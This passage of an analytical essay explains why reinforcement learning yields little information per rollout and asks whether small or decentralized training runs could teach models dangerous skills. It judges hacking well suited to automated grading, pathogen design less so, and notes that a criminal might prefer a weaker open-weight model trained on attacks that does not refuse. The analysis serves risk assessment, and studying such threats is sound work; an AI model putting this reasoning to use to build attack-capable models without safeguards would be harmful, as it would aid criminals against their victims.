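Teaching an existing model one skill takes much less compute. Ord gives a reason in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025). Late in pretraining, a model can learn about 3 bits of information from each token, while in reinforcement learning a score of right or wrong provides at most 1 bit for the whole rollout. For a 10,000-token rollout, that is about 30,000 times less information per token. A run with 900 rounds of 4,096 rollouts would yield at most 3.7 million bits, or less than half a megabyte.

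Ord suggests this is why reinforcement learning is good at teaching a narrow skill in depth but poor at teaching many things at once. DeepMind's Go program, for example, became superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe. Ord also warns against reading too much into the ratio, because it is based on the most a model could learn, and one bit about success can be more useful than many bits of ordinary web text.

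Some benchmark results fit this account. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up around the time reasoning models appeared, though progress on other measures did. In that test, a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on this setting.

The runs on grail and on Pluralis's Macs show that small groups can teach a small model a narrow skill. To teach a dangerous skill, they would need a model that already succeeds occasionally and a way to grade its attempts. Hacking suits this kind of training fairly well, because a program can check whether an attack on a test system worked. Pathogen design suits it much less, because no program can reliably tell whether a design would work, and laboratory experiments are slow and expensive.

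The resulting model could cause harm even if it is no better than the leading ones. Companies put safeguards on their models, so a criminal may find a weaker open-weight model more useful if it has been trained on one kind of attack and doesn't refuse to help.

A run as small as Pluralis's hardly needs to be decentralized, because one rented GPU would be enough. Scattered machines make the biggest difference for runs that are too large for a few rented GPUs but small enough for a network of volunteers. Nobody has yet shown that a run of that size on an open network can make a strong model much better than any model the public can download.
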